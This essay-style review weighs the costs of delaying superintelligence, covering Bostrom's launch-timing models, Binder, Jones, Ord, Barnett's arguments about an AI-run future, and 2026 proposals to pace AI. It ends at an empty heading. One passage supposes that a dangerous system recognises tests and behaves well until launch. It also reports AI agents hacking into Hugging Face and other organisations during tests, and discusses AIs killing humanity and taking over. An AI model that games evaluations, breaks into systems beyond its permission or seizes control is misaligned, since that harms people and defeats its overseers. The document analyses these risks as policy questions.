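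Suppose the system is ready and the risk is 20 per cent. Four months of work halve the risk, and after that it falls by a tenth of its remaining level each year. At Bostrom's death rate, fewer than 1 per cent of people die in those four months, so the pause is clearly worthwhile. Waiting another year would lower the risk by only one percentage point, while 2.5 per cent of people would die, so the launch should go ahead. But at the present death rate of 0.76 per cent, people would do better to wait almost five more years. The advice to keep the pause brief therefore also depends on the death rate.

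The case for hurrying through the first stage and then pausing also depends on someone being able to pause at the right time. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it couldn't pause for two years on its own without losing its lead. Hurrying through the first stage would be a bad choice if no pause followed.

In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is when it is ready. The risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, and Bostrom treats these figures as equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails equals its current risk. If we ignore the improvements between tests, passing the first test would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50 to about 20 per cent, and passing the second would lower it to 12. Failing the first test would raise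 the estimate to 80 per cent.

With tests like these, the best plan is to launch after good results and wait after bad ones, rather than set a fixed date. Bostrom finds that testing improves outcomes on average, in some scenarios because people can launch sooner and in others because they launch at a lower risk. But he assumes that a dangerous system is no better at passing tests than its risk implies. If it could recognise a test and behave well until the launch, researchers would learn very little from two passes.

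### Old and young

The best launch date differs from person to person. Someone who can expect to live ten more years has a death rate of about 10 per cent a year, and under the basic rule she should accept a launch once the risk is below 48 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that a successful launch would bring. If she cares only about how long she will live, she has no reason to accept any serious risk until she is older.

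Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour launching superintelligence sooner. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them can't wait long. A rival view is that people who reach about seventy have had a full life, so the interests of the young should count for more, which would favour a longer delay. He replies that extra years may seem unattractive in old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

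The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show who is worst off. Bostrom ranks people by how their lives would go without superintelligence. A prioritarian could rank them instead by how their lives actually turn out. By that ranking, a child killed at ten by a failed launch is far worse off than a man who dies at 85 while waiting for a successful one, so giving priority to the worst off becomes an argument for delay.

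### The survival of humanity

Bostrom cites an earlier and simpler model, which Binder published in 2021. Binder looked for the launch date that gives humanity as a whole the best chance of survival. While people wait, they face other threats of extinction, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, and a successful superintelligence would protect them. If β is the yearly probability of extinction from these other threats, the launch should take place when its own risk has fallen to

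β/(β + r).

This is Bostrom's formula with m₁ set to zero and β in place of the individual death rate. The change makes the recommended wait much longer, because deaths from heart disease and old age don't bring humanity closer to extinction. In one of Binder's examples, β is 0.1 per cent a year and the risk of the launch falls by 10 per cent a year. People should then wait until the launch risk is about 1 per cent. From a starting risk of 20 per cent, that takes 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic model.

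Binder also considered governments and companies that care mainly about their own survival. A government that saw a 1 per cent annual chance of its own destruction would launch at a risk of about 9 per cent. He concluded that publishing a new safety technique could increase the danger to humanity by making a launch safe enough for such a government but still too dangerous for everyone else.

That is possible, but publishing the technique need not increase the danger. Suppose it reduces the risk from 12 to 8 per cent, and the government launches at once. Without the technique, the government would have waited about three years and launched at 9 per cent. Publishing increases the danger only if others would have used those three years to stop the launch or make it much safer.

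### Wealth and longer life

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. In the simple model of the working paper (Jones 2023, *The A.I. Dilemma*), each year of using advanced AI makes everyone 10 per cent richer and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. He says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

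The average American consumes about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times as much. A 1 per cent risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain from using the AI. As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to their consumption, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

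How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

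If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, it is as bad as losing 12 per cent of consumption, and people should not use the AI at all. This is true for all three values of γ.

The cautious cases change so little, even when AI brings enormous wealth, because well-being in them has an upper limit. With γ at 2, an average American now has a well-being of 6 on Jones's scale, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. She therefore shouldn't accept a risk above one in seven, even for infinite wealth.

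Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, explains the model for non-economists and mentions a tentative estimate that AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing growth above 30 per cent a year for at least a decade this century. With growth of 30 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent a year, the total risk accepted under Jones's formula rises from 33 to 55 per cent when γ is 1, but only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent when γ is 2.

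Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra possessions. Jones finds that people should therefore accept much larger risks if AI also reduces death rates. In a version with a single gamble, someone with γ at 2 or 3 would accept a risk of at most about 2 per cent for faster growth alone. If AI would also halve the death rate, even someone with γ at 3 would accept a risk of about 25 per cent.

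A rough calculation can produce a figure of that size. If 1 per cent of people die each year and people discount the future at 1 per cent a year, the rest of a life is worth 1/0.02, or 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. A 75 per cent chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so people should accept at most a 25 per cent risk of immediate death in exchange for the lower death rate.

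The argument for accepting high risks in Bostrom's paper therefore depends mainly on the promise of very long lives. Someone who thinks superintelligence would make people rich but do little about ageing should accept a much smaller risk, unless extra wealth stays valuable to people who already have a lot.

### Many deaths for a few long lives

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his models could also stand for the expected share of people who die. One critic used this to recast the now-or-never model as an offer in which a superintelligence is certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, which is more than the 40 expected without superintelligence, so the model favours accepting, although almost everyone would find the offer horrifying.

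Bostrom answered that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that it leaves out too much to show when the risk is acceptable. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people in a lottery and allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are the same. He also pointed out that people in a lottery have equal chances but end up with very unequal lives.

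The critic wasn't satisfied, because the later models also accept large risks. For people now alive, a launch with a 19 per cent risk of killing everyone has the same expected result as killing one and a half billion of them so that the rest can live for centuries. If future generations matter at all, the launch is worse than the certain killing, because it might leave no one to have children.

Bostrom's first answer is right about the now-or-never model. His appeal to the difference between killing and letting die is harder to accept from a consequentialist, and it's doubtful whether launching a superintelligence is merely allowing something to happen. The point about unequal lives is stronger, because a consequentialist who cares about equality can prefer a shared risk to a lottery with certain victims. But she should then also count the inequality between people who die waiting for the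 launch and people who live to see it.

### Consent and preferences

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate, but the developers of a superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

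A majority can't consent on behalf of the minority, so a vote wouldn't make the launch like an operation on a willing patient. A vote against launching would also affect people who didn't agree to it, including dying patients who would have taken the risk. Still, a consequentialist has good reasons to want a vote. Companies stand to gain fame and profit from a launch, so they are poor judges of what it is worth to others, and asking people is the most direct way to find out.

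Häggström suspects that the answers would be very different from Bostrom's. He guesses that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and an 85-year-old might answer differently from a 25-year-old. He also complains that Bostrom sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a 95 per cent risk, but that result comes from a case in which waiting would never make the launch safer.

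People also care about more than their own lives. Bostrom argues that the effects of family affection on the preferred launch date roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. That is plausible, but many people also want humanity to continue after they die, and hardly anyone has an opposite wish to offset it.

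### Advice or exercise

Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong in practice. The disclaimer doesn't reassure Häggström, who calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusions if anyone objects. Häggström fears that politicians and AI executives will use the paper to justify going faster.

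Bostrom replied to similar complaints by saying that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that philosophers should examine the parts separately. He also pointed out that the paper's title includes the words "existing people".

Philosophers often work out what follows from a theory they don't accept, but a busy minister could easily take this paper as advice. The abstract says without qualification that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery, and the paper ends with a slogan that Bostrom offers as its possible practical upshot. One version says it is "clear" that people will live longer on average if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while another says only that this is "plausible". If the minister also took the eight-month delay literally, she would be relying on a death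 rate about three times too high.

### The people left out

Critics most often complain that the models leave out everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom replied that governments do much the same, since they spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live in later centuries. One critic answered that governments plan to store nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

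The critic is right about the difference, and even a small concern for humanity's survival can change the best launch date. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, and the death rate is Bostrom's high one, launching after five years instead of eight months would lower people's life expectancy from about 1,121 years to 1,094, but it would also reduce the risk of extinction at launch from 19 to 12 per cent. Anyone willing to give up 27 years of life expectancy to improve humanity's chances by that much should choose the longer wait.

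## Counting people who do not yet exist

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted the future people whom his 2026 model leaves out and reached a very different conclusion about how long people should be willing to wait.

### The loss from a second's delay

Bostrom started with the roughly ten trillion (10¹³) stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each star could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. For every second that humanity delays settling the supercluster, more than ten trillion people who could have lived never do.

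The loss is larger if minds can run on computers. Bostrom used an estimate that one star's energy could power 10⁴² operations a second, and assumed that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. On these figures, the supercluster could hold 10³⁸ minds, and each second of delay would lose about 10²⁹ lives.

He assumed that these lives would be worth living, and that a person's happiness counts just as much when many other people are happy too, and when it comes later. Bringing settlement forward by one second would add over a thousand times as many lives as there are people on Earth today. On these assumptions, no ordinary charity could do as much good, so a utilitarian apparently ought to spend her life speeding up technology.

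### Why safety outweighs speed

But humanity might die out before it settles anything. Extinction loses the whole future, while a delay loses only as many years as it lasts. Let T be the number of years a settled civilisation would survive, D the length of the delay in years, and Δp the amount by which the delay reduces the probability of extinction. If every settled year is worth the same, the delay loses about D/T of the future and gains Δp of it. It is worthwhile when

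Δp > D/T.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years, which matches Bostrom's figure. A delay of ten years is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than one in 100 million.

The number of lives per second doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both sides equally. On Bostrom's lower estimate, a ten-year delay loses about 3 × 10²¹ lives, and increasing safety by one percentage point gains a million times as many.

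In "Astronomical Waste", subtitled "The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development", Bostrom works out the cost of delay before arguing that safety matters more. It is therefore a mistake to accuse him of ignoring that cost. The paper's title may have caused some of the confusion. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now often use the phrase for what humanity would lose through extinction, although it originally meant the loss from delay.

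Bostrom advises utilitarians to minimise existential risk, so a delay is right only if it reduces that risk, and wrong if it increases it even slightly. One in 100 million is too low a threshold for delaying AI, because waiting leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might have removed. If those dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, as in Binder's example, ten more years of them add about one percentage point to the risk of extinction. The delay would have to make AI safer by at least that much.

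The comparison also depends heavily on discounting. Bostrom thought the waste would still be enormous with some discounting. But at 3 per cent a year, a ten-year delay loses 26 per cent of the future's discounted value, and one percentage point of safety is worth only about four months of delay.

### Reaching the same future sooner

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord examines what humanity gains when all kinds of progress arrive early. He plots the value of each year on a graph, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Advancing progress by a year moves the rest of the curve a year to the left.

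Suppose that a year of human life on Earth is worth 1 unit now, and that humanity's last years will be worth 10 units each. If the end comes on a fixed date, for instance when the sun burns out, advancing progress by a year means that humanity skips a year worth 1 and gets an extra year worth 10. But progress might itself cause the end, perhaps through a weapon that kills everyone soon after its invention. Advancing progress by a year then also brings the end a year earlier, so humanity loses a year worth 1 and gains nothing. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

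If v₀ is the value of a year now and v₁ the value of a year at the end, advancing progress by δ years is worth about

- (v₁ − v₀) × δ if the end date is fixed,
- −v₀ × δ if the end moves too.

A delay has the opposite effects. Delaying everything by ten years would lose 90 units in the first case and gain 10 in the second.

Neither formula includes the length of the future, so an earlier arrival is worth the same whether humanity survives for a million years or a billion. Preventing extinction is worth a thousand times more in the billion-year case. If humanity would last a million years and spend most of them near its best level, advancing progress by one year without changing when humanity ends is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one in a million. Ord thinks it would be much easier to raise the chance of survival by that amount.

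A permanent speed-up has larger effects than a single advance. If progress always ran 1 per cent faster and this also brought humanity's end forward, humanity would spend 1 per cent less time at every level of progress and lose 1 per cent of its future. But Ord suspects that many apparent speed-ups only bring forward something that would have happened later anyway. Farming, for example, began independently in at least five parts of the world.

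Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he insists that he isn't arguing against progress. The case for progress looks stronger in one of his footnotes than in his main text. If the final years would be ten times as good as the present, advancing progress is good in expectation as long as there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the end date is fixed. If they would be a million times as good, a one-in-a-million chance is enough.

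Progress could also lengthen the future by protecting people from asteroids and volcanoes. Ord replies that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 1,000 a century, and that progress seems to have introduced larger risks. Still, even a small natural risk can matter more than the change of date. If the risk is 1 in 100,000 a year and later technology will remove it, getting that technology a year sooner saves an expected ten years of a million-year future.

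A ten-year delay to all kinds of progress would leave people facing the same AI with the same knowledge of how to control it. Bostrom's argument supports a pause only if safety research advances and institutions improve while AI development is paused. Unlike a uniform delay, this "differential progress", as Ord calls it, can change how human history ends.

### If AI took over

In 2025 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the usual case for delaying AI overlooks a difference between extinction by asteroid and extinction by AI. An asteroid would leave the supercluster empty, but an AI that killed everyone might go on to fill it. Impartial utilitarians count every being that can feel or have preferences, whatever its species, so they can't treat the replacement of humans by AIs as the loss of all future value. Barnett compared this replacement to one generation of people dying and the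 next taking over.

In an earlier post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett considered three moral perspectives. He concluded that a long delay was clearly beneficial only if one values the survival of the human species for its own sake.

Let f be the value of an AI-run future as a share of the value of a human-run one. Preventing an AI takeover then saves only 1 − f of the future, and a delay is worthwhile when

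Δp × (1 − f) > D/T.

If an AI-run future would be 90 per cent as good as a human-run one, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to one million years, rather than ten million. Barnett's objection therefore reverses the conclusion about a ten-year delay only if AIs would do almost exactly as well as humans, or better.

Critics told Barnett that the stakes justify a delay even if we are unsure about the AIs' values. He answered that the uncertainty applies in both directions, because AI values could be better than human ones and a delay could leave worse values in control permanently. He concluded that people should focus on the effects they can estimate, such as those on people now alive.

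Barnett is right that uncertainty alone doesn't favour delay. The case resembles what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where there are serious reasons on both sides. But that doesn't make the two futures equally good in expectation, and there are several reasons to think an AI-run future would be worse.

One reply is that the AIs might not be conscious. If they feel nothing, a universe full of them may be worth no more than an empty one. An impartial utilitarian can use this reply without being sure that they aren't conscious. If there is a 20 per cent chance that they aren't, and their future would otherwise be as good as ours, f is 0.8.

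*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* answers that various physicalist views, which treat consciousness as a physical process, suggest that AIs would be conscious. That may be right, but it leaves some doubt. Barnett's 2024 post gives a better answer, which is that a human-run future might also depend on enormous numbers of AI workers, and whether they were conscious would depend mainly on which kind was cheaper to make. Doubt about AI consciousness would then reduce the value of both futures. Anyone who relies on Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ minds also has to accept that a computer can be conscious.

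### What an AI civilisation would want

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, thinks Barnett's 2024 post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* pays too much attention to the economy. He argues in the comments that nearly all the value in the future will come from beings who deliberately try to create it. Even if two civilisations both aim at good experiences, one could get a hundred times less value from the same computing power because they disagree about which experiences are best. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to move towards views like his after long reflection, but is less confident that AIs would.

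Barnett replies that most humans aren't utilitarians, and that AIs trained on human writing will share many of our moral concepts. He also points out that an AI that selfishly makes itself happy adds as much happiness as one that makes another AI happy. Greenblatt answers that selfish beings have little reason to create many others, so far fewer beings would exist to be happy.

Another commenter imagines a million possible sets of values, including "Rohin's values", which some humans are known to hold. If AIs receive a thousand of these sets at random, there is a one in a thousand chance that Rohin's values are among them. Random selection exaggerates the difference between humans and AIs, since training on human writing makes some values much more likely than others. But utilitarians know that some humans care about everyone's welfare, and they have no comparable evidence about AIs. An AI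 that had killed eight billion people to gain control would also have given them reason to doubt its concern for others.

This is probably the best reply available to an impartial utilitarian. It doesn't give humans any special status, and it would favour the AIs if there were good evidence that they would create more well-being.

Other people prefer that humanity continue. One of Barnett's critics said he would value a human civilisation more than an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. An impartial utilitarian can't use this reply, although she can count the wishes of people who hold the preference. The wishes of eight billion people would weigh very little in a sum that includes 10²³.

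A consequentialist with a different theory of the good can give human continuity a value of its own. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* suggests a reason: our lives are valuable largely because they are part of an ongoing human history. AIs trained on human writing might carry on some of that history, but it is doubtful that they would be continuing it if they killed everyone.

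Barnett uses a thought experiment to gauge how much people care about the survival of the human species. In one future, everyone alive enjoys another hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens take over the world. In the other, everyone has two years of misery and a painful death, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first future, and infers that the survival of the species isn't their main concern. He is probably right, but the two futures also differ in what happens to everyone now alive. If both began with the hundred years of utopia, most people would presumably prefer to be succeeded by humans rather than aliens, which would suggest that they care about the species' survival even if it isn't their main concern.

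### Whether possible people count

The narrow person-affecting view removes the astronomical numbers. The main argument for it is that someone who never exists doesn't suffer from not existing and can't complain about it. A couple who decide against having a child haven't wronged anyone.

It also protects people who are alive now. If 10²³ possible people count fully, even a tiny change in their chances of existing outweighs anything that could happen to the eight billion people alive today. Barnett finds it ghastly that a moral theory could make everyone alive count for almost nothing.

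Adding up possible lives also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with 100 units of well-being each have one trillion units in total. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each, have twice as much. The simplest form of the impersonal view implies that the second population is better, which most people find very hard to believe.

But the narrow view has implications that are just as hard to accept. It gives no weight to people who are certain to live in 300 years, so it permits burying nuclear waste in containers that will leak by then. It also permits creating a child who will live in constant agony, unless this harms someone who already exists.

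A broader version counts everyone who will exist. In 2003 Bostrom explained why this makes little practical difference. Almost any large policy changes who is later born. Those people would not have existed under a different policy, so the choice hardly ever makes them better or worse off. Another version counts the misery of possible people but not their happiness. That rules out creating the child in agony, but it also suggests that it would be best to have no future people, since any large population will include some miserable lives.

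*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that there is no good reason to prefer an unknown contemporary to an unknown successor. The argument is persuasive for successors who will exist whatever we do, but it doesn't show that we should bring more people into existence.

Giving possible people less weight than living people isn't enough to limit their influence, because there could be so many of them. If each counts for a thousandth as much as someone alive, 10²³ of them still count for as much as 10²⁰ living people. Anyone who wants extinction to be a great loss without dominating every decision has to put an upper limit on their total weight.

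In 2003 Bostrom also considered what follows if possible people don't count. The loss from extinction would then be about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people alive at the time. He thought this comparable to other continuing tragedies, such as poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but not always the top priority. But he argued that there might be at least a 1 per cent chance that some of those people would live long enough to enjoy the settled universe. They would then have an enormous stake in both speed and safety. He modelled the trade-off between the two in 2026.

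### Tiny chances of enormous value

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) observe in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that recent defences of longtermism all appeal to the astronomical scale of the future. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the danger of AI would also weaken the case for longtermism, since many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century.

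Even very serious doubts, however, may not change the result of a simple expected-value calculation. On Bostrom's lower estimate, about 3 × 10²⁹ people could live over a billion years. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion billion would be worth about 300 billion lives. By this calculation, a government that had to choose between funding that reduction and saving a billion people from certain death should fund the reduction.

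*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a similar example. Suppose there is a one in a trillion chance that humans will colonise the galaxy, which would make the population a billion times larger for billions of years. That chance is worth at least a million years of life for everyone alive today.

Ignoring any probability below some limit repeats the mistake of Parfit's nuclear engineer, because many small risks can add up to a large one. An upper limit on total value avoids this problem, but it implies that beyond some point, additional happy lives hardly matter.

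*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* also considers discounting the distant future because we know so little about its moral value. At a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, an endless future that was always as good as the present would count for only as much as 1,000 years of the present. Sidgwick allowed less certain effects to count for less, so he could accept this discounting if our ignorance grows at a steady rate. But nobody knows the right rate, and how much the distant future counts depends on it.

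The objection is much weaker when the probabilities aren't tiny. If a delay would reduce the risk from AI from 10 to 9 per cent, it would have a one in 100 chance of preventing extinction, and people insure their houses against less likely disasters. Nor does the argument depend on humanity filling the supercluster, which may well be extremely unlikely. Ord notes that a typical species lasts about a million years and ours is about 300,000 years old. If ten billion people live in each century for only another 10,000 years, a one-point reduction in the risk is worth ten billion lives in expectation, more than are alive today.

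The objection is stronger against a delay that might reduce the risk by one in a billion. Nobody could measure such a small effect, or be confident that the delay wouldn't increase the risk instead.

### A ten-year delay on different views

Suppose that delaying AI by ten years would reduce the total risk of human extinction from 10 to 9 per cent but cause the deaths of 200 million people now alive. If humanity survives, it will last a million years with ten billion people in each century, or 100 trillion people in all. Suppose also that the delay loses ten years' worth of future lives, or one billion, an assumption that favours opponents of the delay.

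For the eight billion people now alive, the added safety saves 80 million lives in expectation, so the delay causes a net loss of 120 million. The table shows only the expected number of lives, not how long they last.

| Who and what counts | Balance for the delay, in lives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | −120 million | Go ahead |
| People now alive, with the end of humanity as bad as 20 billion further deaths | +80 million | Delay |
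| Everyone, if an AI-run future is worth nothing | +999 billion | Delay |
| Everyone, if it is 90 per cent as good as a human one | +99 billion | Delay |
| Everyone, if it is exactly as good | −1.1 billion | Go ahead |
| Everyone, if it is 10 per cent better | −101 billion | Go ahead |

If we count everyone, including people who do not yet exist, the delay is right if the AI-run future would be worth less than about 99.9 per cent as much as the human one. The deaths caused by waiting therefore matter very little compared with whether the AIs would do better or worse than humans.

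On the narrow view, those deaths decide the matter. The corrected estimate of 15,300 deaths per day of delay, which used invented numbers, would give about 56 million deaths over ten years instead of 200 million. The delay would then save 24 million more people now alive than it killed, so delay would be the better choice in the first row too.

Someone who can't decide between the views might weight each verdict by how likely she thinks it is to be correct. Suppose she is 99 per cent confident that only people now alive count, and 1 per cent confident that everyone counts and an AI-run future is worthless. The weighted total then favours delay by almost ten billion lives, so her decision depends on a moral view she almost completely rejects. If she thinks tiny probabilities of vast value shouldn't settle every choice, she also has reason to limit the influence of unlikely moral theories.

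## Weighing a slowdown of AI in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed that their own systems had broken into other organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By the end of November, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for limits on AI progress, and both companies had delayed some of their training.

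### What each side counts

Employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Dario Amodei of Anthropic repeated the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants companies to keep training new models but improve them more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. He weighs this benefit against the risks of losing control of AI, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, and economic disruption. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend.

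Amodei counts both benefits and harms, but he doesn't subtract one from the other. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei's forecast is right, a two-year delay would lead to many more such deaths. He argues for the delay without estimating those deaths or how much it would reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. The last two are good reasons not to give up AI permanently, but a one-year pause would lose only one year of the benefits, and people could still build AI safely afterwards. His strongest reason against a pause is therefore the rivalry with authoritarian states.

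Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal on the same day. They want to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and to raise the limit as safety methods improve. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the benefits they count, including scientific discoveries, treatments for diseases and national security. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Most people would probably agree, but companies have to choose between different chances of losing control, and OpenAI's statement doesn't specify whether a 5 per cent chance is acceptable.

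Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that their treaty would have no time limit, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They regard disaster as almost certain. If they are right, delaying superintelligence would sacrifice very little, because it would almost certainly kill everyone before it could cure them. A year's delay would lose at most 620,000 lives in expectation if the chance of success were 1 per cent, but could lose 50 million if it were 80 per cent. Their case depends on their being right about the odds, and they still have to count how a ban on computing and algorithms research would affect less dangerous kinds of AI.

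President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and protect American dominance. Trump counts the benefit of winning but leaves out the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. He also assumes that a slower America would lose. Whether it would depends on how much China slows down and on the size of America's lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to preserve the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and protecting models from theft.

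### A break-even figure

About 62 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. Suppose AI would prevent a share s of those deaths, and a slowdown delays it by D years. For people now alive, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than

s × D × 62 million / 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 × s × D percentage points.

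If AI would have prevented every death, a one-year delay has to reduce the risk by 0.76 percentage points. If AI would have prevented a tenth of them, 0.08 percentage points is enough. For a two-year delay, the figures are 1.5 and 0.15 percentage points.

These thresholds are low. Suppose AI would prevent every death. Someone who thinks the risk is 20 per cent, and that two more years of work would reduce it to 18, should still accept the delay. But someone who thinks the risk is 0.5 per cent should reject it, because even eliminating the risk wouldn't save enough lives.

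The calculation treats all deaths as equally bad. Suppose AI would give everyone ten more years. People who die during the delay lose ten years each, while people killed by AI lose about 50, the 40 they have left on average plus the extra ten. Counting years lost instead of deaths lowers the threshold for a one-year delay from 0.76 to 0.15. If AI would let everyone live for many centuries, both groups lose about the same number of years, and the threshold stays close to 0.76.

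Delay also postpones improvements in the lives of people who would have survived anyway. If AI would make everyone's life 10 per cent better, a one-year delay would lose the equivalent of 820 million years of ordinary life. That loss would justify a threshold of about 0.23 percentage points even if AI saved nobody. But AI could also make lives worse, for example through unemployment or surveillance, and a delay would postpone those harms too.

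Counting future people makes extinction much worse, which lowers the threshold. The threshold stays above zero because a delay also prolongs other dangers that AI might have removed.

### How long the delays would be

A pause in one part of a company's work may hardly delay AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects of Amodei's proposals using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One is a waiting period during which a company can't use a new model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic has promised to try 14 days on its own. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, by at least six weeks.

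The delays in the table are Lifland's estimates. For the waiting periods, they are estimates of how long AI that could do nearly all white-collar work would be delayed, and for the pretraining delay, of how long dangerous capabilities would be delayed. The other figures follow from the break-even formula, assuming AI would prevent every death.

| Measure | Delay to AI | Deaths | Fall in risk needed, in percentage points |
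|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 340,000–510,000 | 0.004–0.006 |
| 14-day waiting period | 4 weeks | 4.8 million | 0.06 |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 3.5–5 months | 18–26 million | 0.22–0.32 |

Lifland expects the pretraining delay to have so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. The estimates for the waiting periods are the middle of a wide range, and they assume that companies follow the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

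Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day wait is absurdly short. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, the waits will add up to 84 days.

Häggström thinks the likely result is that everyone dies at the end of those 84 days. If so, the delay is worthwhile even if it makes AI no safer, because it gives 8.2 billion people a total of 1.9 billion more years of life. Abandoning the project would then be far better, as he says. But he also says that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. For a consequentialist, that depends on whether one company's stop would delay the disaster or its rivals would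 cause it at almost the same time.

Lifland wants a much longer delay than Amodei does. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If it took ten years, the delay would have to reduce the risk by up to 7.6 percentage points.

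Amodei and Lifland disagree about how quickly safety research would produce results, and this affects whether a short delay is better than none, as well as how long the best delay would be. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and stays there for seven years, until a breakthrough in the eighth year reduces it to 5 per cent. A two-year delay would be worse than none, because it would lose as many as 124 million lives without reducing the risk. An eight-year delay would be better than either, because it would reduce the risk by 15 points and would need a reduction of no more than 6.1 points to make up for the lives lost.

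### Two pauses in practice

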